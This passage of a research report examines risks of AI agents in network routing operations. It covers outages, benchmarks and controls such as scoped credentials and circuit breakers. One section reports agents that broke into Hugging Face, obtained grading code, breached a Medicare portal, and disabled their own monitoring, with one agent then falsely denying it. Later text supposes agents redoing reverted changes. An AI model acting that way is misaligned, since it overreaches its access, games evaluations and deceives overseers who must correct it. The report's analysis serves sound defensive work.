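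It is also unclear whether the bad advice led to the six-hour outage. Roytburg's headline links the advice to the website's crash. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous software deployment but has not said which incident involved the wiki.

Amazon attributes that incident to systems that let one engineer's error spread further than it should have, and maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI. Here too, the advice and the weak containment both seem to have mattered. Unlike in the Kiro case, a person changed the live system using their own permissions, so limiting the agent's permissions would not have helped. An agent that only reads and advises could contribute to a routing error in the same way, for example by describing a filter as unused because an old document lists it that way.

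### The DN42 agent and the record on BGP

The closest documented case to an agent working with BGP comes from DN42, a separate network on which hobbyists practise running BGP and DNS. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account. On 9 May 2026 an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, saying that its user wanted an index of the network. They told it to follow the registration guide, and it later submitted a registration request. It used AWS servers for the project. DN42 members misled it for amusement and tried to trap it in pointless work. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

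Lan Tian could see what the agent wrote but had to infer its operator's intent. It seems to have been an erroneous agent, which pursued its assigned goal without regard to cost. The members' pranks may have added to the bill. The account describes wasted money and doesn't suggest that the agent disrupted DN42's routing. About two months earlier, another agent had registered correctly, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table.

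No public account appears to attribute a BGP outage to an AI agent. None of the published explanations for the routing failures at Facebook, DQE, Cloudflare and Microsoft mentions an agent. This is only weak evidence that no agent has caused such an outage, because routing data seldom show why a route leak happened, and an operator can describe a faulty change in detail without mentioning that an agent drafted it.

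### The outages of November 2026

Several large American services failed within a few days of one another in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. According to the official explanations, separate faults caused the failures.

Microsoft 365, which includes email and office services, began to fail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the impact ended at 16:10 the next day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to the company's email service. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary report traced the defect to a July update meant to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft had released the update gradually, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without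 trouble. The company's load tests had missed the defect because they used only older, weaker machines, which were less prone to it.

At the time, nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same gateways after a separate failure, and North American use was at its daily peak. Some servers stopped responding, and the traffic management system sent their users to the remaining ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were unresponsive. Spreading the original traffic over the remaining fifth would give each server five times its usual load. Servers that engineers brought back online failed again as soon as they received traffic. In the 2025 AWS outage, overload also continued after its original cause had ended.

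The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide on 13 November from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The agency said a flood of data had destabilised old equipment on its telecommunications network (statement reproduced in Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). About 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. All of the roughly 3,500 airborne aircraft landed safely.

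The excess traffic came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. L3Harris, which runs the network, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised when both sites were blocked. The FAA then turned off a broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and about 60 similar ones. It was still investigating the root cause when it issued the statement. A faulty network change is therefore a plausible explanation, but the FAA has not confirmed it or mentioned an AI agent. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, reports that officials saw no sign of a cyberattack or a link to Microsoft's outage.

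On 16 November some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using the bank's services. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and an internal NSA network for classified information also had outages that week.

### Claims that AI was to blame

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested on 16 November that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Walker (2026) reports this in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, along with the views of several experts who doubted it. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring software company Honeycomb said the incidents had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind known for decades, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that people tend to see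 patterns in coincidences.

Counts of outages support this caution. Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five. November stood out mainly because the failures came close together and affected so many people.

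Some headlines went much further than the evidence. A Fortune headline on 17 November described bank accounts and airline tickets as under attack from "rogue AI". The next day, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported in the same magazine that officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. Tangermann (2026) blames AI in the headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but the article is about updates that organisations installed to protect themselves against attackers with AI. It also quotes Mullin as saying, a day after his first remark, that new technology on top of very old computer systems had overwhelmed them.

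AI-written code could still have contributed to these outages. Companies use AI for much of their programming, and neither Microsoft's explanation of the July update nor Chase's short account of its bug establishes who or what wrote the faulty code. But a mistake in AI-written code shipped in an ordinary release is different from an agent changing a live system by itself, and nobody has published evidence of either in these outages.

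### Hurried patches for flaws that AI found

AI probably contributed to some of the outages indirectly. AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly, and organisations hurry to install fixes because attackers have similar models. Installing a fix changes a live system, so it can cause an outage even if it closes a real flaw.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes had caused the outages. Later statements gave the claim more support. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. On 24 November, Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking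 tech outages*, reported that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, had given a similar explanation on the record. Betz's phrase for the cause, "real-time AI cybersecurity patching", leaves some doubt about whether AI only found the flaws or also helped to apply the fixes.

The number of patches has grown sharply. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. If one fix in 100 caused a problem, a company installing all of Microsoft's fixes would have to catch 14 faulty ones in a month instead of one or two, with less time to test each.

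People in the industry interpret this differently. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, calls it a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance regards it as a necessary phase that should ease as companies repair the underlying flaws. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are cutting out tests and safeguards to go faster.

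The patching explanation does not fit every outage. Microsoft's defect came from an update that had been running since July, and the FAA has described a flood of traffic, not a security fix. For the banks and the NSA, the explanation is plausible and comes partly from people in a position to know, but no technical report yet shows which patch broke which system.

This indirect effect could reach routing and DNS before agents have permission to change anything there. Routers and DNS servers also run software that needs security fixes. An AI system that only reports flaws can still increase the number of changes people make and shorten the time they spend checking each one.

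### Agents that pursued other goals

The mistakes at Amazon and on DN42 look like agent errors rather than misaligned conduct. Evidence of misaligned conduct comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of a separate episode on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

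OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Like the Kiro dispute, the lawsuit concerns whether to blame the agents' conduct or the company that let them act.

Another of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters for infrastructure because a network affected by someone else's agent may need help from the agent's operator to find the cause, as Cloudflare needed DQE's help in 2019.

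Two cases OpenAI described on 20 October are more relevant to network operations, even though they did less visible damage. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence in completing a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an agent was mistaken or misaligned, even for the company that built it and holds its records.

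An agent that weakens monitoring could let a damaging staged rollout continue. If the agent also gives a false account of its actions, engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place, so they would need records that the agent cannot alter.

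## AI agents in network operations: current uses, test results and expected risk

AI agents have caused no known BGP outages, possibly more because operators restrict what agents can do than because the agents are reliable. In the accounts published so far, most agents in network operations read data, diagnose faults and suggest changes. A few can apply changes, within narrow limits.

### What operators let agents do

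Bilal and colleagues surveyed research up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 systems whose developers had tested a language model on network or IT operations tasks.

| What the system may do | Number of systems | Where the developers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | 1 | In production |
| Use tools to diagnose faults | 7 | Five in production, one as an early live prototype, one in a controlled setting |
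| Propose changes, or apply them within limits | 5 | One in an operational case, four in controlled settings |

None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. Some companies describe their systems only in engineering reports or not at all, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers have tested than of how common agents are.

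The best-known agent system run by a network operator is Meta's Confucius. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had used it for two years and built more than 60 applications on it. Confucius divides a job into steps, records which steps depend on which, and carries them out with Meta's existing management tools. Meta's usual network validation then checks critical operations. The figure of 60 applications does not show how many of them can change the live network.

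Meta expects some of its agents to make changes. Meta (2026) describes giving each agent its own credentials so that the company can decide, for example, which agents may modify a particular database. This description covers Meta's infrastructure in general, not only its network.

ByteDance and Alibaba have built assistants that help engineers diagnose and locate network faults. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) describes keeping a person in the loop as the industry's practice.

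ShowNet is a temporary network of about 700 devices that engineers build each year for a trade exhibition in Japan. In 2025, 105 of them used a chatbot that could look up design documents and run commands on routers from several manufacturers. A field study of its use, *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026), found that 85.1% of the chatbot's commands had no syntax errors. The engineers rated fewer than a tenth of its answers, and found 68.1% of those helpful. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, which is now outdated. The researchers had disabled the chatbot's ability to change configurations because a faulty change could have disrupted the exhibition, so the study did not test how safe its changes would be.

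Industry bodies rate network automation on a scale from Level 0, fully manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, estimates that typical operators are at Level 2 or 3. The estimate covers all automation, including ordinary scripts.

Equipment makers such as Cisco, Nokia and Juniper sell controllers that translate a request for a service into settings for each device. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) predicts that AI agents will increasingly work through such controllers. One of the researchers works for Nokia, so the forecast comes partly from a vendor. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) cites no survey for its view that few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly.

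Many operators will therefore rely on a person's approval, which may be a weak safeguard. *LLM4Net* (2026), another proposal to the Task Force, raises the question of how to keep human review from becoming "a procedural confirmation".

### How often agents complete network tasks

Researchers mostly test agents on emulated networks, in which ordinary computers run router software and mistakes harm nobody. In the older tests, agents failed most tasks. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), earlier called NetPress, tested agents using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on planning data-centre capacity, repairing routing faults and correcting the rules that decide which programs may communicate. The agents got 24% of the tasks right on average, and the best agent stayed below 60%.

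Newer models did no better on two harder tests published in April 2026. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gave agents five tasks and up to 100 steps for each. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its 75 runs, and the other three models in 5% to 12%. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its runs on a basic routing task but about 17% on the BGP tasks. The paper reports 25 runs of each task per model, which would make 125 runs instead of 75, so the rates for individual tasks are less certain.

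Protogeros and colleagues tested how well nine AI models could repair 231 faulty networks, which had 20 to 754 nodes and up to eight faults at once. The faults typically affected less than 1% of the configuration lines. Each model received the configuration files and a list of what no longer worked, and had to propose a complete repair in one answer. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks. The models did worse on larger networks, and when a network had several faults, they often found one and overlooked the rest.

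An agent has an easier job when it can try a change and see the result. Liu and colleagues let agents do this in 480 tasks generated from 96 templates, 41 of which concern BGP. Each agent had 20 turns to inspect the routers, change their configuration and test the outcome. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 85.2% of the tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B completed less than 10%. The tasks came from manuals, tutorials and practice labs, so they may also have been more familiar to the models than operators' networks would be.

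DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in about 71 of its 480 runs. In roughly 55 of these it ran out of turns, which an operator would notice. In the other 16 or so it submitted a wrong configuration as finished, which is more dangerous because an operator who trusted the agent's report would have put the error into service.

More reasoning did not always help. With its "thinking" mode on, the same model completed only 73.8% of the tasks. In 7.9% of the runs it submitted without trying to configure anything, often after the test had rejected an incorrectly formatted action.

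Nearly all the models named in these tests are outdated, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. The newest, DeepSeek V4, is from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Current agents would probably complete more of the tasks.

### How often agents break something that worked

Operators can tolerate an agent that fails but leaves the network unchanged. Damage to working services is a bigger concern, and the tests measure it less well. For example, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) has 640 incidents based on 54 kinds of fault, but it scores diagnosis, not repairs.

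Protogeros and colleagues measured damage most directly. For each healthy network they listed the properties that held, such as which routers could reach which addresses. After each repair they calculated a regression rate:

regression rate = newly broken / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault breaks 90 properties. A proposed repair restores 60 of them, leaves 30 broken and breaks 10 others that had worked. The regression rate is 10 / (60 + 30 + 10), or 10%.

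Average regression rates ranged from 2.0% to 13.9%. A few very harmful repairs can produce the same average as many slightly harmful ones, so these rates do not measure what share of repairs caused damage. A model may also have a low rate because it attempted little, as with GPT-OSS-20B, which had the lowest rate and repaired almost nothing. Comparing Claude 4.5 Opus with GPT-5.2 is more informative, because Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks and had a regression rate of 3.5%, compared with 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

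Twabi and colleagues counted "meltdowns", such as an agent repeating a command four times in a row or issuing three destructive ones within five commands. GPT-5 had both the highest success rate and the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%, because it made longer and more ambitious attempts. Most of the tasks began with unconfigured routers, so the agents probably did much of the damage to their own unfinished work. But some agents tested by Zhou and colleagues broke things that had worked. One assigned incorrect IP addresses and cut existing connections, and another deleted a running program.

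The most successful agents were checked least thoroughly for damage. Liu and colleagues tested for an unwanted effect only if the task explicitly prohibited it, and they acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes. This is a serious gap for BGP, since the Miami router in January 2026 would also have passed a test that checked only whether Bogotá's addresses were reachable.

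Bracciale and colleagues found no damage to existing customers in any of 88 runs. They suggest this was because the agents gave up when they got into difficulty and because the network kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake for one customer could not affect another. Routes that an operator announces to other networks are not separated this way.

Even a long series of harmless runs is weak evidence that damage is rare enough. If n runs cause no damage, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of damaging runs is below about 3/n. For 88 runs, treated as one group, that limit is 3.4%. Bracciale and colleagues consider one damaging run in 100,000 an appropriate target for a network operator. Showing that an agent meets this target would require about 300,000 runs without damage.

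| Test | Most successful model | Success | Damage to working parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 24% on average across agents | Some agents broke working connections |
| Twabi and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 24% | Meltdowns in 38.7% of runs, which is not a damage rate |
| Protogeros and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | Average regression rate of 8.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | Only partly tested |
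| Bracciale and colleagues, September 2026 | One model throughout | 0 of 6 or 6 of 6, depending on the interface | None in 88 runs |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the software around the model. Bracciale and colleagues asked an agent to add two sites, move two and remove one for a customer with 25 sites. When the agent could type any command on the routers, it failed all six times, each time with about 85% of the connections in place. In the other version, the agent filled in a structured request, and separate software turned it into commands, checked the result and could undo it. The same model succeeded all six times, in three steps instead of 40. Someone had to write and test that software first, and it can only carry out requests its designers anticipated.

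Emulated networks also leave out much of what made past outages severe. Zhou and colleagues warn that real systems have missing measurements and hidden dependencies that are hard to reproduce. A test network is unlikely to include an audit tool with an unknown bug, like Facebook's, or engineers whose phones stop working when the routers fail.

### Why agents could add risk

Expected damage grows with the number of changes, so an agent that makes fewer errors per change than an engineer can still cause more damage if it makes many more changes.

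| | Engineers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty changes | 10 (1%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Faulty changes that pass the checks (5%) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The agents make half as many errors per change, but they make ten times as many changes, so five times as many errors reach the network. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the errors if the same people have to read all the extra changes.

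Wide permissions increase the damage from each error. An agent needs access to many tools to handle tasks that nobody scripted, and it may also inherit an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. Bracciale and colleagues cite a study in which models given the same instructions took more unsafe actions when they could use tools than when they could only write text.

Several operators might also use the same model, so their agents could make the same error at the same time. Suppose ten networks each have a 1% chance of a serious agent error in a given week. If the errors are independent, two or more networks fail in the same week about 0.4% of the time. If the errors always coincide, all ten fail together 1% of the time. The average number of failures is the same, but joint failures are harder to recover from because operators and their customers rely on other networks for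 help. Rogers, for example, had to give its engineers SIM cards from competing companies.

No published study appears to have measured how often one model makes the same mistake in different operators' networks. Some indirect evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave each model five versions of every task, with different addresses, device names and similar details. Differences between versions of the same task accounted for 33% to 86% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and its settings. A model that fails in one network may therefore succeed at the same job in another, which suggests that its errors across networks would coincide only partly.

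Other failures in the same test are more likely to recur. Some agents substituted other addresses for the ones the task specified. The researchers suggest that these agents were following familiar patterns from their training data. If so, a model would be prone to the same error in every network where it was used.

Agents can also interfere with one another. The configuration tests above each used one agent at a time, so they provide no evidence about this. The best evidence comes from the cluster experiments by Lyu and colleagues, which used tasks chosen to produce conflicts. A company can make its own agents take turns, but nobody can enforce this among agents that different companies use to adjust their routes. No published experiment appears to have tested that situation.

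### Why the added risk may be small

Ordinary automation can already cause large outages, as it did at Cloudflare, Google and Amazon. An agent that replaces a script and has the same permissions can do no more damage with a single error than the script could.

This reply is more convincing where an agent replaces a script than where it takes over decisions that engineers used to make one at a time, such as whether a routing filter is still necessary. Those decisions were not automated before, so errors that used to be occasional could become frequent.

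Differences between networks should also limit how many of them the same mistake can affect. Operators buy equipment from different manufacturers and write their own routing policies, so a wrong command for one maker's router may be invalid on another's. But all operators use BGP, and those with the same make of router also share its peculiarities, such as the meaning of "internal" on Juniper routers, which contributed to Cloudflare's leak in Miami.

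Agents may also prevent outages by catching people's errors. In tests by Protogeros and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was much better at finding faulty routers than at repairing them. It scored 76.5 at finding them, on a scale where 100 means identifying every faulty router without flagging a healthy one. An agent can do this kind of work without permission to change anything, so the benefit is a good reason to let agents review changes but a weaker reason to let them apply changes.

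Better design can also reduce agents' own errors. *MeshAgent*, published by Microsoft, describes a system that gives a language model explicit rules about a network and lets it decline to answer when its confidence is low. The operator can then pass the hardest cases to an engineer. The system achieved more than 95% accuracy across three network-management applications.

People ended most past outages within hours, so one mistaken change is very unlikely to cause a permanent loss of the internet. The harm can still be serious, as when emergency calls failed during the Rogers outage. Repairs could take longer if agents do the daily work and engineers lose practice.

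The replies seem sufficient for mistaken agents as long as the agents mainly read data and propose changes. They become less convincing as operators let agents apply changes, because the published tests do not come close to showing that damage is rare enough. Operators that allow this are relying mainly on their other safeguards and on unpublished experience.

### How a misaligned agent changes the estimate

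The calculation above assumes that errors are accidental and independent of the checks. This may not hold for a misaligned agent, which could make harmful changes that it expects to pass. The checks could then miss a much larger share of these changes than of accidental errors. The success rates in the tests are also less informative for such an agent, because they measure whether it can do a job, not which goal it will pursue when it has access to a real network. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but if it is misaligned, it could also pursue the unintended goal more effectively.

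The most important difference is that a misaligned agent may need its change for its own goal, so it might make the change again after engineers undo it, or mislead them about what it did.

Engineers can begin to restore service after an ordinary fault as soon as they know the cause. If a misaligned agent caused the outage, they would first have to make sure that it could no longer change the network, because it might undo their work, and the outage would continue while they did this. Past outages are therefore a poor guide to how long this kind would last, since nothing in those cases was working against the repair.

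Engineers may not know at first which kind of agent they are dealing with. If they cut off every agent that causes a fault, they lose the help of those that were merely mistaken and could have explained what they did. Cutting off the agent is probably still the better choice when the fault affects routing or DNS, because a few more minutes of unwanted changes could do far more damage than a slower diagnosis.

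We have no data for estimating how likely any of this is. None of the network tests described above examines whether an agent accepts having its changes reversed. Even for cooperative agents, there is little evidence on whether their changes can be undone. Liu and colleagues left rollback procedures out of their tests, and Bilal and colleagues found no operational system with an independently assessed way of undoing an agent's changes.

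## Controls on changes made by agents

In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup task was meant to find and remove the prefixes of customers who had asked to leave. Suppose an operator gives that job to an AI agent. The agent draws up a list, a person or a program approves it, and software applies it to the routers. If the list is wrong, people have to notice, stop the agent and restore the routes. The operator can place a control at each of these steps. No single control would have stopped all the large outages since 2019, and some controls caused or prolonged outages.

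### Four requirements for operators

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, set out four requirements for using language models in network operations:

- The system that proposes a change has no authority to commit it, meaning to put it into effect.
- Each proposal has a form that software can check against the operator's policies, the formats its equipment accepts and rules about which addresses must stay reachable.
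- The operator applies changes in a controlled way, monitors the network afterwards and can recover if the result is not what it expected.
- A record links each request to the information behind it, the results of the checks, the actions taken and their effects.

The process should also fail safely when measurements are missing, a tool is unavailable or the request is ambiguous. Three of the eight researchers work for Nokia, which sells network equipment. The researchers derived the requirements from a review of existing systems, not an experiment, so the evidence that each one prevents outages comes mainly from past incidents. In the language-model systems they reviewed, the authority to commit changes lay outside the model, so the first requirement matches what developers of these systems already do.

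### Credentials for one job

Cloudflare's cleanup task had permission to delete any customer's prefix. If the server had accepted deletions only for prefixes with a customer's request on file, the faulty list would have done no damage. An operator could similarly restrict an agent's credentials to certain prefixes, routers or kinds of edit.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the fullest official advice on these controls. It was written by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. For high-impact actions, the operator should give the agent just-in-time credentials, which are issued when needed and expire when the job is done. The system should also check the agent's permission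 at every action, because permissions checked only at start-up can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Kiro, by contrast, reportedly had all the permissions of the engineer using it.

Narrow credentials take work to define, and an agent with too few permissions will stop partway through legitimate jobs. Engineers may then widen the permissions to avoid the interruptions. The permission checks can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a central service authorise every request, but this service must keep working during an outage, when both agents and engineers may need it for repairs.

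### Separating proposals from commits

If authority were separated, the cleanup agent could only submit its list, and another program would decide whether to delete anything. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests dividing such work among agents with distinct roles, such as one that reads data and another that acts, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. DQE's route optimiser had no such division in 2019, so it both invented prefixes and put them into service.

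Separating the agent from the program that commits its changes achieves little if that program accepts whatever it receives. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program with wide permissions carries out a request for somebody who lacks those permissions. The committing program therefore needs its own information, such as the customers' original requests, with which to check the agent's list.

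Dividing the work also creates new places where a request can be misinterpreted. The February outage began when the cleanup task and the server interpreted the same request differently. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will standardise the format of such requests so that software can check whether they are properly formed. An agent and a committing program would need an equally strict format, and the program should reject an incomplete request instead of inferring what it means.

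### When approval becomes routine

Approval helps most when the reviewer sees the effect of a change, for example that it would delete 4,306 prefixes when only three customers had asked to leave. A person who saw thousands of prefixes on a deletion list would probably have stopped the February change, but people had reviewed only the code that produced the list. In the January leak, a reviewer would have seen nine deleted lines that looked harmless.

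The number of changes also affects how carefully people can review them. If an agent makes 10,000 changes a month and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 830 hours, which is full-time work for roughly five people. Reviewers with that workload will probably start approving changes out of habit. If only 200 of the changes require approval, reviewers can spend half an hour on each, for a total of 100 hours.

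The operator then has to choose the right 200. Rogers's system for rating risk classed the deletion of a routing filter as low risk because earlier work had gone well. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, based on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be reversed. By that standard, deleting a filter or a customer's prefix would always need approval.

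Approval also takes time, and an agent that finds a fault at 4 a.m. may have to wait for someone to wake up. Operators could reduce the delay by approving some emergency actions in advance, such as restoring a configuration that worked an hour ago, as long as each action has a fixed limit.

### Checks against rules and a model of the network

Software can check every change without getting tired. The simplest checks compare a proposal with stated rules, such as "never announce to a provider a route learned from a peer". To apply this rule to the January edit, the software would have needed a simulation of the network that works out which routes each router would announce under the new configuration. The simulation would have shown Cloudflare announcing Meta's routes to its providers, so the edit would have failed the check.

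Operators can also apply checks designed for incoming routes to their own announcements. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) notes that the network responsible for a 2025 leak had not used its RPKI filter on outgoing routes, which would have stopped the leak.

A check can enforce only the rules its designers wrote, and Microsoft's safety check in July 2026 had no rule about the combined effect of taking many devices out of service. A model of the network can also differ from the real network, as Cloudflare's test data did in February. If the model's programmers had misunderstood what "internal" means on a Juniper router, the January edit would have passed the check.

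Someone has to keep the model of the network up to date, and engineers lose time whenever a check rejects a good change. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a rejected proposal goes back to the language model with the reasons for the rejection. This lets an agent correct a formatting error without help. But the agent may keep adjusting the proposal until it passes, without identifying the fault, so a person should review proposals that are repeatedly rejected.

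### Staged rollout of a routing change

Some errors appear only when a change reaches the live network. A staged rollout limits how many users they affect. In 2025, it confined a faulty scheduler at Meta to one data centre. That June, Google applied a faulty quota record without a staged rollout, which caused a worldwide outage of its cloud services.

Routing changes are harder to stage than software changes. Cloudflare announces its customers' prefixes from many cities, so if an agent withdrew them in one city first, traffic would move to the others and the measurements might look healthy until the last city withdrew them. Starting with a few prefixes and withdrawing those everywhere would be better. One per cent of the 4,306 prefixes is 43, which the cleanup task would have removed in about two minutes. The rollout would then pause while software checked whether those customers' services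 still worked.

How long the pause needs to be depends on the quality of the measurements. In February, 17 minutes passed before failures on one of Cloudflare's own websites drew attention to the problem. A ten-minute pause would have ended too soon, unless Cloudflare had been monitoring its customers' services directly. The company has since said it is working on such monitoring. Bad measurements can defeat a staged rollout altogether, as happened at Microsoft in February 2026.

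With five stages and a 20-minute wait between them, even a correct change takes at least 80 minutes. That delay is acceptable for removing old prefixes but not for blocking an attack in progress. Cloudflare sends updates quickly to the least critical parts of its system and more slowly to the most critical. Some changes, such as publishing a ROA, cannot be staged.

### A circuit breaker at 100 withdrawals

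A circuit breaker stops a process that changes too much or too fast, even if every earlier check has approved it. The February figures show roughly what one could have achieved. Cloudflare's task withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in the 50 minutes from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC:

1,100 / 50 = 22 withdrawals a minute

If Cloudflare had set a limit of 100, the task would have reached it after 100 / 22, or about 4.5 minutes.

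| | What happened | With a stop at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the stop | 18:46 | About 18:01 |
| Prefixes withdrawn | About 1,100 | 100 |
| Share of the 4,306 prefixes | About 25% | 2.3% |

The estimated time is based on a steady rate of withdrawals. If the task started slowly, the breaker would have stopped it later, but still at 100 prefixes. The breaker would probably have acted before anyone at Cloudflare noticed a problem at 18:13. At a steady rate, the task would have withdrawn about 370 prefixes by then.

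A limit on speed alone would have been less reliable. If Cloudflare had set a limit of 30 withdrawals a minute, the task would never have reached it and could have removed all 4,306 prefixes in about three and a quarter hours. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the total number of changes, counted across all its agents.

The right limit depends on how many prefixes customers normally remove. If they usually remove five a day, a limit of 20 would protect more customers than a limit of 100. A low limit will sometimes block legitimate work, such as when a customer with 150 prefixes leaves, and a person then has to approve an exception. A limit also counts all prefixes equally, so the first 20 removed could include a hospital's.

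Mass withdrawals of routes can be correct. APNIC links a drop of 5,500 routes on 28 April 2025 to the blackout in Spain and Portugal. If a breaker had kept those routes in place, other networks would have kept sending traffic to equipment without power. A breaker should therefore restrict withdrawals that software requests and allow those that routers make because a link or site has failed. Only the operator can distinguish between the two, which is another reason why RPKI cannot serve as the breaker.

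After the outage, Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker that would stop new addressing data from reaching its network. The breaker could also act when customers' services begin to fail. Limits on the number of routes work on the same principle. Rogers lacked such limits, as did Verizon's connection to Allegheny.

### Detecting a bad change

Some bad changes don't produce a large count of anything, so operators also use anomaly detection, which compares current activity with what is normal for the network. A review by the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom shows that a good detector does not guarantee a quick repair.

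At 10:02 on 2 July 2026, Swisscom added a new routing table at two of its connections between networks. Routers in 42 virtual private networks then began to announce and withdraw the same routes in an endless loop, which increased the load on their processors. *Incident Post mortem Network Anomaly Detection Analysis* (Du and Graf, 2026) reports that the company's detector raised an alert because of the excessive withdrawals.

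| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July, 10:02 | Configuration change starts the loop |
| 16:18 | Staff begin to analyse the alert |
| 16:40 | They trace the activity to the connections between networks |
| 17:36 | They reach the team responsible |
| 3 July, 13:13 | Engineers shut down the affected connections and the loop ends |

Customers lost no traffic, so Swisscom could postpone the repair to the next day. But more than six hours passed between the change and the first human analysis. Cloudflare's cleanup task would have withdrawn every customer prefix if it had run for that long. A fault that removes routes therefore needs an automatic stop, although an alert is enough for one that harms nobody yet.

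Du and Graf report that three of the detector's six checks reacted, but they describe only two of these, one for withdrawals and one for lost BGP sessions. The checks that did not react look for symptoms such as missing traffic, which did not occur. This supports using several kinds of measurement, because a system that monitored only traffic would have found nothing wrong. The review covers a single incident and gives no false-alarm rate. Swisscom also had language models analyse the data, and Du and Graf call the preliminary results impressive but give no error rate.

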